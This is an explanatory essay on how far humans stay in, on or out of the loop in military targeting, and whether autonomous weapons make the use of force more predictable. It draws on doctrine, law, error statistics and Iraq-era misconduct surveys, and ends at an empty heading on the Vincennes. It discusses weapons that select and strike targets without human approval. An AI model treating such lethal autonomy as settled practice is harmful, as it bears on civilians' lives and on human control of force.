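# Human roles in military AI decisions and their effect on predictability

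## The human's place in a targeting decision

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, decide whether they may attack it, and carry out the attack. Machines have long helped with this work and now do more and more of it. Software sorts surveillance footage and proposes targets. Some weapons, once a person switches them on, find and strike targets without anyone approving the strike. Governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of this work people should still do.

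Part of that disagreement concerns predictability. People judge targets inconsistently, often while frightened, angry or tired. If machines don't have those weaknesses, letting them decide might make the use of force more consistent and predictable. Whether it does will depend on which decisions machines take over, so it helps to look at who does what in a single strike.

### One strike, step by step

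Suppose an army is holding a river crossing, and a surveillance drone spots a truck leaving a farm ten kilometres behind the enemy's front. Under a tarpaulin on the truck's bed is something long that could be a rocket launcher or irrigation pipe.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the handling of an unplanned target, such as this truck, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff do essentially the same work on planned targets over three or four days, but they may have only minutes to deal with the truck.

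Finding a target starts before the drone takes off, when commanders tell their staff which kinds of target matter most and intelligence officers plan where to look. An analyst following that plan notices the truck and nominates it for a closer look.

To "fix" the truck is to identify it and determine its position. Staff turn more sensors on it and try to answer up to three questions: whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of vehicle it is, and what its driver seems to intend. Someone also has to decide whether the truck justifies taking a sensor off another job, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. Tracking then means keeping it in view. If it disappears under trees, the staff may have to identify it again, because the truck that comes out may be a different one.

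The decision is made in the fourth step, which the doctrine calls "target" and which can take the longest. Staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon to achieve it and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. They check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how a force may fight). Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the strike. The U.S. Air Force wants to give that authority to whichever command post has the best picture of the situation and a direct line to the weapon's operator. For some sensitive targets, the decision belongs to someone above the joint force commander.

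At the engage step, someone confirms again that the truck is hostile, and the order goes to the operator, who must receive it, understand it and fire. Afterwards, analysts assess the result against what the commander wanted and may recommend a second strike.

### What the law asks of the people deciding

Three duties under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to the decision. The Turkish news outlet Anews summarizes them as telling civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm, and taking feasible precautions. Each duty requires something different of whoever is looking at the truck.

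The principle of distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. If a truck's tarpaulin covers pipe, the truck is a civilian vehicle and nobody may attack it. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the law presumes that they are.

Proportionality applies even when the target is military, such as a truck carrying a launcher. An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Striking the launcher may therefore be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a crowded bus. The rule doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so two conscientious officers can disagree about whether the same strike is lawful.

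Precautions include verifying the target, choosing a weapon and a moment that spare civilians, and calling off the strike if the facts change. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, an article on how software affects proportionality assessments, treats these as steps that attackers must exhaust before and while they weigh the harm. On that reading, an officer who could wait two minutes for a civilian bus to pass can't skip the wait and then argue that the harm was proportionate.

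### In, on and out of the loop

Now run the strike three times with different amounts of machinery.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement (a single use of force against a target) before it happens. Much of the rest can be automated. Software can spot a truck, classify the shape under its tarpaulin, rank the truck above other targets and plot the approach, and the munition can steer itself for the last kilometre. But the strike can't happen until an officer approves it, so if she is unsure or looking at another screen, the truck is not attacked.

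With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, an armed drone detects a truck, matches it to a target profile and starts its attack while an officer watches on her display. If she is unsure or looking elsewhere, the attack goes ahead, whereas it would not if the drone needed her approval. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how many seconds she has to intervene and what the display shows her.

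When a human is out of the loop, no one approves or supervises individual engagements after the weapon is activated. For example, a commander might send the weapon to patrol a stretch of road for two hours with instructions to attack rocket launchers, and nobody on his side would see a target before the weapon hit it. According to Anews, the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

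Weapons that fit this last description predate the current interest in AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, cites Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and destroy radar emitters. A newer example is the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as autonomous. It can reportedly select and engage targets without operator control.

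The same weapon can be used with the human in more than one of these positions. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security reasonably concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends both on what its engineers made possible and on what its users allow. An observer can't tell which arrangement is in force by looking at the drone.

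### The American categories

The United States sorts its weapons along similar lines. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that the White House in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update, contains three definitions:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
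- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, supervised ones to a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones to a human out of the loop. The match is slightly inexact. Under the directive, a supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, since it can attack without any action by its supervisor. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon need not approve every shot. She can select a group of targets at once, or launch a "fire and forget" missile that homes in on its target without her.

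One approval can cover a group of targets, but the Department of Defense limits a target group to a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. "Any tank of this model" doesn't qualify. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then seek out and attack the tanks one by one, and whether the commander's approval to attack the formation covers this.

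The category also determines whether a weapon needs senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. A supervised drone that searches for trucks would not be exempt. Three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review for urgent military need.

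The directive doesn't prohibit any of the three categories. Its general test is whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Much of that involvement happens well before a target appears.

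### Decisions people make in advance

In the out-of-the-loop strike, nobody approved the attack on this truck, but many people shaped it. Engineers wrote the target profile that the launcher matched. Testers chose the conditions for testing the weapon, and lawyers reviewed the weapon. Other people wrote the rules of engagement, and the commander chose the road and the two-hour window.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks that humans keep control in one sense, because commanders define the mission for a robot just as they do for a soldier. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations' disarmament office, he writes that "at the highest level, a human is still in the loop". In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) describes a view that goes further, that an engineer exercises some control simply by coding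 part of the targeting in advance. He argues that this isn't enough, because decisions on force need an active and engaged mind, and a kill switch that nobody will ever touch doesn't provide one.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but differ over whether a judgement about a class of cases can stand in for a judgement about one case. The officer in the loop judges a particular truck on a particular road, while the engineer and the commander judge trucks of a certain kind, without knowing that this one will turn up. Judging early has real advantages, because nobody is shooting at the engineer, colleagues can check her work, and testers can try it out. But she lacks the details of the particular case. If a farmer loads pipe that looks like launch tubes, an officer watching the screen has some chance of noticing, whereas the engineer would have had to anticipate that case.

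### Decision-support systems

Software can also change the outcome of a strike by finding, ranking or recommending targets while leaving the decision to a person. Such software is called a decision-support system. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write that autonomous weapons operate only in the phase of targeting in which forces carry out a mission, while decision-support systems are used across several phases. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI, and some writers count landmines among them.

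Errors also lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If an autonomous weapon's software mistakes a pipe for a launcher, the error can lead straight to an attack. In a decision-support system, the same error does harm only if a person acts on it, so that person is a safeguard as long as she actually checks the system's output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that she may come to passively approve whatever the system recommends.

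In practice, the line between decision support and weapons can blur. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes intelligence processing and target nomination as decision support, but it also lists "last mile targeting" under weapons, where a munition with limited autonomy, or one that has lost contact with its operator, finishes the attack using its own software. An officer could therefore approve a strike that nobody can call off in its final stage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, instead proposes that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, regardless of what delivers the explosive.

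### The argument for taking people out

The case for moving people further from the decision, in so far as it rests on predictability, has four premises:

1. Emotion and differences in judgement make human uses of force vary.
2. Machines lack these sources of variation.
3. Replacing people with machines therefore makes force more predictable.
4. More predictable force is easier to control and to answer for.

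In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin writes that soldiers fight in conditions for which "no human being was ever designed". He lists the consequences: revenge after heavy losses, frustration, fear, and pressure to produce a body count. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. Engineers can also build it without anger, panic, or what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit under stress of bending new information to fit what one already believes. For example, an officer who lost friends to rockets yesterday might mistake anything under a tarpaulin for a rocket launcher. Investigators have pointed to that habit as a cause of the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes.

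Arkin concludes from this that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. This conclusion differs from the third premise, because a weapon could break the law less often than soldiers and still fail in unforeseen ways, or be perfectly predictable and unlawful every time. He also qualifies his conclusion heavily. He had tested his own system, a prototype, only in simulation. He expected robots to outperform soldiers "not soon and not easily", wanted them to work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and supported a moratorium in the meantime.

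States have also made parts of this argument. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, says these weapons can reduce harm caused by operator error, the operator's mental or physiological state, and his "ethical, religious or moral values". Strikingly, this puts an operator's conscience on the same list as his mistakes. Russia also comes close to the third and fourth premises when it says that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make it more predictable and so promote compliance with the law. But people set those limits, and Russia attributes the predictability to them, not to the absence of an operator. A 2018 US white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes claims that automated targeting functions improve accuracy and reduce risk to civilians,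 which are different benefits from predictability.

So the third premise follows from the first two only if machines add less variation than they remove. Neither Arkin nor these governments offer support for this.

Some opponents would reject the conclusion whatever the evidence on that point, and more predictable machines would not answer their objections. *Robots and respect*, a philosophical article, grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but still concludes that such targeting is wrong, for reasons that don't depend on its results. Article 36, a British campaign group, objects that autonomous weapons and AI-driven targeting both undermine a body of law built around moments of "morally engaged human decision-making".

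Other critics dispute the premises themselves. According to Anews, the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and it worries about accountability, which should improve under the fourth premise. The International Committee of the Red Cross contradicts the third premise, warning that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to predict and limit, and that this makes it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians.

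## What it means for a use of force to be predictable

Russia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) seem to disagree about how predictable autonomous weapons can be, but both could be right about the same weapon because "predictable" can mean different things. An engineer may mean that the weapon performs as it did in trials, while a soldier may mean that he knows what it is about to hit.

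### Two kinds of predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in tests. Operational predictability is how well someone can anticipate the system's individual actions where it operates.

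Suppose engineers test a truck-hunting drone on 1,000 vehicles and it classifies 980 of them correctly. Its technical predictability is high if it also gets about 98% right at the front, and low if snow on the tarpaulins cuts that figure to 80%. UNIDIR warns that autonomous systems won't always perform in the real world as they did in development.

But even with a steady 98%, a commander can't tell what the drone will do on this road this afternoon. He has sent it out for two hours without knowing which trucks will pass, or whether a bus will be alongside one. Conversely, the drone's crew may be able to anticipate most of what it does even when the test results no longer describe it. After a week of snow, for example, they may have learned that it ignores anything white.

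The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines predictability narrowly as knowing the process by which a system works, and broadly as knowing the outcome of using it. An anti-personnel landmine is predictable in the narrow sense but not the broad one. It goes off when anything over a certain weight presses on it, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when. The same is true of a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy. Its user knows what kind of signal will trigger an attack, but not which radar will send that signal or whether civilians live beside it.

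Fencing the minefield would make the landmine more predictable in the broad sense, but better engineering would not. The ICRC accepts that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, operating time and area can make its consequences more predictable, a view close to Russia's. The ICRC still expects every autonomous weapon to remain somewhat unpredictable, because the weapon's surroundings trigger the attack.

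The ICRC has also recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such a ban would be hard to apply because predictability is a matter of degree. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under some conditions if it could do hardly any harm.

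### Reliability, accuracy and understanding

Reliability is how consistently a system works as intended. A landmine that always detonates under the right weight is reliable, even if nobody knows who its victim will be. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that reliability depends on the task and the user as well as the weapon. A drone that is reliable when a trained crew uses it against tanks in open desert may be unreliable when a new crew uses it against trucks in farmland.

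Accuracy is how often a system is right, or how close it comes to the true value. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy can't distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. Imagine two programs that each classify 90 out of 100 trucks correctly. The first gets the same ten wrong every time, all of them carrying irrigation pipe. The second has a one-in-ten chance of getting any truck wrong on any attempt.

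Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and they average this over all tasks. The first program scores 1 because it either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The second scores about (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. A commander can avoid the first program's mistakes by keeping it away from farms, but has no comparable way to avoid the second program's mistakes.

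A weapon can be consistently wrong. If its target profile classifies every long load as rocket tubes, it will attack every pipe truck it detects. Anyone who knows this can predict the next attack, but using the weapon near farms would still be unlawful.

A weapon can also be accurate on average even when no one can predict where a single round will land. If a rocket launcher's rounds scatter evenly around the aim point, the average point of impact is on target, but any one round may land 200 metres away in any direction. More test firings would make the army surer of the average, but people in a village north of the target still wouldn't know whether the next round would hit it.

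Engineers sometimes also use "predictability" to mean that a system's stated confidence is a good guide to its success. Rabanser and colleagues split this into calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. A drone that reported 80% confidence for every truck could be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the operator decide which trucks to check.

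A system is understandable if people can grasp why it does what it does. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that the people who deploy a weapon mostly don't need this understanding. They need to know when the weapon will work and when it won't, which training can teach them. He compares advanced AI systems to animals in combat roles, which soldiers can work with safely without fully understanding what drives them. In his view, explanations mainly help designers and people investigating what went wrong. Article 36 holds that users do need a sufficient understanding of a weapon, because without it they lose predictability.

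Wood's case is strongest where the fighting resembles the training. A crew that has watched a drone handle hundreds of trucks can predict how it will respond to another truck. If the enemy starts carrying launchers in milk tankers, that experience is little help, and someone who knows which features the software relies on has a better chance of guessing what the drone will do.

### Who is doing the predicting

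The people involved in a strike have different things to predict and different knowledge. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, write that predictability depends partly on the surroundings and partly on how well the person in question can understand the system, and that it is neither fixed nor universally measurable.

The operator has to predict individual actions. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines control over an autonomous system as the operator's ability to predict its behaviour where it is being used, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it does fail. Scharre argues that a complex system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, contrary to the common claim that such systems are simply unpredictable. The operator's difficulty is knowing where those conditions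 end.

Her commander may care less about any one truck than about the whole operation. He wants to know roughly how many launchers the drones will destroy and how many mistakes they will make. He can be fairly sure of these totals even if he can't predict any individual strike, much as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn.

A lawyer reviewing the weapon has to predict further ahead than either of them. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state adopting a new weapon must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The lawyer does this before anyone has chosen where or when to use the weapon. Much of her evidence comes from tests, so technical predictability matters a great deal to her. If the weapon performs differently in combat than in tests, her conclusion may no longer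 hold.

To a farmer, a use of force is predictable if he knows what to avoid doing so that he isn't attacked. If a weapon always strikes trucks with long covered loads, a farmer who knows this rule can leave the tarpaulin off. But armies have good reason to keep target profiles secret, so a weapon that its operator can easily predict may be unpredictable to the people living where it is used.

An enemy who knew how a weapon would behave could use that knowledge to hide launchers or draw fire onto something else. Scharre lists exploiting an autonomous system's predictable behaviour to trick it as one way of attacking such a system. An opponent can learn more by watching a weapon if its behaviour is more regular. An army therefore wants its weapons to be predictable to its own side but not to the enemy.

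### Bias and noise

The argument for handing decisions to machines is mostly that doing so reduces variation. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, the psychologist distinguishes bias, which is the average error, from noise, which is the variability of the errors.

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe teams of five at a shooting arcade. Each team shares one rifle, and each person fires one shot. One team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye. This bias makes the team's next shot easier to predict, so an onlooker would bet on a sixth shot landing in the same place.

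For judgements expressed as numbers, the two kinds of error add up neatly:

Mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because each error is the difference between the judgement and the average judgement, plus the difference between the average judgement and the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them over all judgements turns the first difference into the variance, which measures the noise, and the second into the squared bias. The cross term drops out because differences from an average always sum to zero.

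Suppose five officers estimate how many civilians are near a target, and the true number is 10. They answer 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Their average is right, so their bias is zero. Their variance is 8, and so is their mean squared error. A program answers 7 every time. It has no variance, but its bias is −3, which gives a mean squared error of 9. Replacing the officers with the program would remove all the noise but make the estimates slightly worse. If the program always answered 8, its mean squared error would be 4, half that of the officers.

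Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, makes a similar point about government agencies. He presents algorithms as a way to eliminate noise but warns that they can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs reflect it.

Noise and bias also need different remedies. Averaging the five officers' answers gives the right number, but averaging five runs of the program gives 7 again. A commander who discovers that the program is always three short can correct it by adding three, which wouldn't work for an officer who is sometimes four too low and sometimes four too high.

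*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to AI models by giving each model the same task many times. It defines "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. This share is 1 for the five officers and 0 for the program. A model with a low value makes consistent mistakes, but it may still make many of them.

Measuring bias requires a correct answer to compare judgements against. Whether a truck carries a launcher has a correct answer, but whether an attack is proportionate does not, so nobody can measure the bias in an officer's judgements of proportionality. Researchers can still measure the noise in these judgements by giving several officers the same case and seeing how much their answers differ.

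Noise arises both between people and within one person. Kahneman, in the interview that Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) excerpts, finds it especially among people whom an organisation treats as interchangeable. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* sets out three forms of it, which translate easily to targeting:

- Level noise: one officer approves 60% of the targets that analysts nominate, while another approves 40% of the same list.
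- Pattern noise: two officers approve equally many targets, but one is stricter near farms and the other is stricter near roads.
- Occasion noise: an officer approves a strike on Monday and, after two nights without sleep, refuses an identical one on Thursday.

Fear, anger and fatigue add occasion noise when they come and go. Differences in temperament and experience between officers produce level and pattern noise. If one program replaces all the officers, level and pattern noise disappear because the same program makes every decision. Occasion noise disappears too if the program always gives the same answer to the same input. But any weaknesses in the program are then present in every engagement.

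### Predicting the total number of mistakes

That matters when a commander wants to predict how many mistakes his force will make over a campaign. Let n be the number of engagements and p the probability that each is a mistake. The expected total is n × p, whether or not the mistakes are correlated. The spread around that total also depends on ρ, the correlation between the errors in any two engagements. If ρ is 0, knowing that one engagement was a mistake doesn't help you predict whether the other was, while if ρ is 1, either all the engagements are mistakes or none are.

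Assuming that p and ρ are the same throughout, the variance of the total is:

Variance = n · p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Each of the n engagements contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of engagements contributes ρ · p(1 − p). With 1,000 engagements, there are 1,000 individual terms and 999,000 pair terms, so even a tiny correlation can account for most of the variance.

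Suppose, using invented numbers, that people carry out 1,000 engagements and have an independent 4% chance of making a mistake in each. They would make 40 mistakes on average, with a variance of 38.4 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 6. In most such campaigns, they would make between 34 and 46 mistakes.

If one shared system makes all 1,000 decisions instead, with an error rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.1 between errors, the expected number of errors falls to 20. The variance is 19.6 × 100.9, or about 1,978, so the standard deviation is about 44. The system makes half as many errors on average, but the total is much harder to predict.

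At a correlation of 0.1, learning that one engagement was a mistake raises the probability that any other was a mistake from 2% to about 12%.

A hidden flaw could produce exactly these figures. In roughly five campaigns out of six, the system meets nothing that confuses it and makes no mistakes. In the sixth, the enemy's farmers carry their pipe in a way that makes it look like rocket tubes, and the system errs in about 12% of engagements, or around 118 times. An army that had watched the system through several campaigns without a mistake might be very confident in it at the start of that one.

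The system's total becomes less predictable than the people's once the correlation ρ between its mistakes exceeds about 0.001, the value at which the two variances are equal. At that level, learning of one mistake raises the probability of another from 2% to only about 2.1%, which nobody would notice by looking at individual cases.

A longer campaign makes the people's error rate easier to predict but leaves the system's as uncertain as before, because a shared flaw doesn't average out. Over 10,000 engagements, the people would be expected to make 400 errors, with a standard deviation of about 20, and the system 200, with a standard deviation of about 443.

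A commander might reasonably prefer the system anyway. If he wants as few mistakes as possible over many campaigns, the system's average of 20 is better than the people's 40. If he has promised an ally that there will be no more than 60 in a campaign, he should prefer the people. A total above 60 would be more than three standard deviations above their average, whereas the system with the hidden flaw would exceed 60 in about one campaign in six.

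Scharre points out that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so he advises armed forces to consider how much damage all the weapons of a type could do if they failed together. He recounts that on the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific, eight of them suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line and were nearly lost. Eight pilots would be very unlikely to independently make the same navigational mistake at the same moment.

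The formula assumes that all 1,000 engagements go ahead. If someone notices the first few mistakes and grounds the system, the total stays small. Scharre values having a person in the loop partly because she can stop later failures, even if she may not prevent the first. Engineers who find a shared flaw can also correct it in every copy of the software, while an army has to retrain its officers one at a time. Neither remedy helps much if the drones complete their engagements before anyone has checked what they hit.

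Counting mistakes also treats them as equal. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that when AI systems act on their own, most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. One strike on a crowded bus could do more harm than twenty on empty trucks, so the total harm can be harder to predict than the number of mistakes.

### People make shared mistakes too

The hypothetical case favours people by assuming that their mistakes are independent. Real officers attend the same courses, follow the same doctrine and read the same intelligence reports. If a report wrongly says that the enemy is moving launchers under farm tarpaulins, many of them will make the same mistake. Emotions can also cause shared mistakes. A bad night affects one officer's decisions, but a rocket attack that kills members of a unit may leave everyone in it angry at once.

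The formula also applies to people. The table keeps the error rates of 4% for people and 2% for the system, and shows how correlated the system's errors must be before its total number of errors becomes less predictable than theirs.

| Correlation between people's errors | Standard deviation of people's total | System's total is less predictable above a correlation of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.001 |
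| 0.001 | 9 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 0.05 | 44 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 62 | 0.197 |

Once people's errors are noticeably correlated, the system becomes less predictable than they are only if its errors are about twice as correlated, because its error rate is half theirs. People whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 are about as unpredictable as the system in the original example. If both had a correlation of 0.1, the system would make fewer mistakes, and its total number of mistakes would be more predictable.

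So the comparison depends on how much more correlated the system's errors are than people's, and there are reasons to expect a difference. Officers who share a false report still judge each truck separately and have different habits, and some will doubt the report. Their level and pattern noise makes them inconsistent, but it also keeps them from all failing together. Copies of one program have no such differences. The program may also rely on the same false report, and then replacing the officers keeps that source of correlation and adds the program's own flaws. However, anger can spread through a unit and lead many people to make the same error, which doesn't happen with copies of a program.

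An army could estimate these correlations by running many batches of tests, with different weather, terrain, loads and enemy deception, and measuring how much the number of mistakes varied from batch to batch. If it instead tested 1,000 trucks on one range in one week, it would learn a good deal about the error rate under those conditions but almost nothing about ρ. To make the comparison fair, it would have to put its officers through the same batches.

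## Emotion and disagreement in human decisions to use force

Emotion and differences in judgement make human uses of force vary, and the case for taking people out of targeting starts from this variation. The evidence on emotion is narrower than people who cite it tend to suggest, and emotion also prevents some killings. Calm, well-trained people also disagree, sometimes widely.

### Robots without fear or anger

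Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons to expect that robots could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Three concern a soldier's state of mind: self-preservation, fear and anger, and scenario fulfilment (seeing what one expects to see). The other three concern equipment. Robots could carry better sensors, combine more information before firing, and report crimes by the soldiers around them. An army could have all the equipment benefits and still leave the decision to an officer.

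Self-preservation is the easiest of these to pin down. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint see a car that isn't slowing down. If the driver is a bomber, waiting may kill them. If he missed the sign, firing will kill a family. Let p be the probability that he is a bomber, L the harm from waiting if he is one, and C the harm from firing if he isn't. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

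A soldier who rates C, the harm of firing when there is no bomb, at 4 and the deaths of himself and his friends at 6 will fire if he thinks the chance of a bomb is above 40%. If only a robot rated at 1 is at risk, the threshold rises to 80%.

So the robot would spare many drivers whom the soldiers would have shot, but a remotely controlled robot would too, because its operator isn't at the checkpoint either. The benefit comes from keeping the soldier out of danger, and she can still decide whether to shoot. The benefit is smaller if a barracks stands behind the checkpoint, because waiting then puts lives at risk.

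Arkin writes that he is "convinced" robots can behave more ethically than soldiers can. But he lists telling combatants from civilians as an unsolved problem, and a robot that can't do that may shoot the wrong person even if emotion plays no part in its decisions.

### What soldiers in Iraq reported

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), the report of a survey usually known as MHAT-IV. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the commanding general in Iraq requested the survey, and the team worked between 28 August and 3 October 2006. Harben (2007), in the Army news release *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, puts the sample at 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. Earlier surveys in the series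 covered only mental health, but this one also covered how troops treated civilians.

The questions were blunt. Respondents said whether they had, for example, "physically hit/kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary". Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, list the soldiers' answers alongside those from the next year's survey:

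| Happened at least once | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Members of the unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% |
| Members of the unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |

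The Army reported that about 10% of soldiers and Marines had mistreated civilians, meaning they had damaged property or hit or kicked someone without need. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. The same was true of troops who had seen a lot of combat and those who screened positive for a mental health problem.

Angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely as other respondents to report such mistreatment, but most of them reported none. If the overall rate is 10% and anger doubles the risk, the rate among angry soldiers must be between 10% and 20%, depending on how large that group is, so at least four in five of them reported no such mistreatment.

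The sample wasn't typical of the whole force. Officials said they had chosen the units with the most combat, according to *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, an Associated Press report (Jelinek, 2007). Respondents also had reasons to keep quiet about what they had done, even on an anonymous form, so the true rates in those units could well be higher than reported.

The survey also does not show that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers who fight more have more to be angry about, and they may also meet more civilians. Warner and colleagues found a similar problem with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in a later sample of 421 soldiers. Those who screened positive for PTSD had about four times the odds of having mistreated civilians, but they had also seen more combat. When the researchers adjusted for combat exposure and other differences, the association with PTSD disappeared.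 Combat exposure was still associated with mistreatment. Each extra point on a 45-point scale multiplied the odds by about 1.07, so ten extra points roughly doubled them. However, only 28 soldiers in the sample had mistreated civilians, which is too few to separate causes with much confidence.

Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, come closer to supporting Arkin. In their statistical model, aggression had the strongest association with unethical conduct, with a coefficient of 0.30, compared with 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and only 0.04 for PTSD. Aggression is not quite the same as anger, but it is close enough to suggest that Arkin is right to worry about soldiers' tempers.

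The effect of fatigue is harder to assess. *Battlefield ethics training*, an article about field exercises with ethical scenarios, cites research linking lack of sleep to being less able to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. People also took longer to decide when tired, although in at least one study their decisions were no worse.

One limit of this evidence for the argument about predictability is that the survey is mostly about conduct on patrol. A program that approves strikes on trucks does not replace the soldier who kicks a man during a house search, and nobody asked the respondents how accurately they identified targets.

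Misconduct is also easier to predict when its cause is known. A commander who knows that a company has just lost two men can expect more trouble from it than from one that has spent the month guarding a warehouse. He still can't say which soldier will lash out, but he can rest the company or put a steady sergeant in charge of the next search. The overall rates also barely changed between 2006 and 2007, although the respondents were different.

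A commander can also train his soldiers. After the 2007 survey, one American division gave its troops a session of 60 to 90 minutes in which their own leaders discussed film clips of soldiers facing civilians. Warner and colleagues compared random samples from one brigade before and after the session. The share reporting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. Reports of hitting and kicking fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, which could be due to chance. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% to 59%.

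The researchers could not randomise who got the training, so something else that changed in those months may explain the improvement. But more time in Iraq generally went with worse conduct, so the soldiers are unlikely to have simply improved with experience. If an hour and a half of discussion can produce even half of this improvement, the fair comparison for a robot is a well-led, well-trained soldier. Arkin's figures predate the training.

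### What the crew of the Vincennes saw

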